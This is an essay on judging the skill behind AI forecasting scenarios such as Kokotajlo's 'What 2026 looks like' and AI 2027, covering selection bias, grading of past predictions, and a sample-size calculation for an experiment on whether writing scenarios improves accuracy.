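People remember "What 2026 looks like" because its forecasts held up well. AI Impacts asked many people for vignettes in 2021, and Kokotajlo's is the one readers still grade. If twenty people with no special skill each wrote a detailed scenario, and each had an independent 5% chance of a record as good as his, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The successful author would become famous, and we would not know how the other nineteen had done.

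This is why Karnofsky looked for people who were famous for something else. Even this may not remove the problem, since readers may have admired the Big Three partly because some of the technology they imagined came true. Luu picked the better forecasters from memory and admits that this could bias the results. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right.

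Grading everyone's predictions is a better remedy. *2025 in AI predictions* grades claims by many people, including some whose claims nobody would otherwise look up. One person predicted that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score listed in the post was about 37%.

A grader can also choose a forecaster who has had one success and check their next forecast. AI 2027 is such a test for Kokotajlo, who was already known for the 2021 story. Its first results were decent, with measurable progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the described pace, according to the AI Futures Project. This is better evidence of skill than the 2021 story alone, though he had four co-authors on AI 2027.

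None of this shows that writing scenarios makes people more accurate. Kokotajlo might have made equally good forecasts in a spreadsheet. To find out, researchers would have to assign forecasters at random either to write a scenario first or to answer the questions directly, and then compare the two groups on the same questions. If the hit rates of the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent claims needed from each group is roughly

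*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If people get 50% of their claims right without a scenario and 60% with one, the experiment needs about 385 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

But claims in the same scenario are not independent, because an author who is right about the speed of AI will be right about many other things. Suppose each scenario contains 35 claims, the number the LessWrong grader found in Kokotajlo's first three chapters, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.1. The 35 claims then carry about as much information as 8 independent ones.

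| Hit rate without a scenario | Hit rate with one | Independent claims per group | Authors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 90 | 12 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 | 49 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 | 197 |

An experiment would therefore need about 100 authors in total to detect a ten-point improvement, and about 400 to detect a five-point one. Graders have so far assessed only three well-known AI scenarios in detail, counting Aschenbrenner's essay, and Kokotajlo was the lead author of two.

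Existing collections of old forecasts are a poor substitute. Open Philanthropy paid Bryce Space and Technology to study at least 400 long-term forecasts and test whether the method behind them affected their accuracy. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the results hard to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to check, few come with probabilities, and they can rarely be compared with a simple alternative, such as extending the previous trend. Very few of the studies he looked at could show why some forecasts were more accurate than others.

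Even a hundred authors would not be enough to test whether writing scenarios improves forecasts if they all wrote about the same few years. Scenario exercises can make dramatic change seem more likely, as happened when Tetlock's experts imagined Canada breaking up. If writing a scenario makes people expect faster progress, the writers will look skilled in a period like 2025 and 2026, when AI moved faster than most forecasters expected, and unskilled when progress stalls. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment over several periods, including at least one in which progress was slower than people expected.
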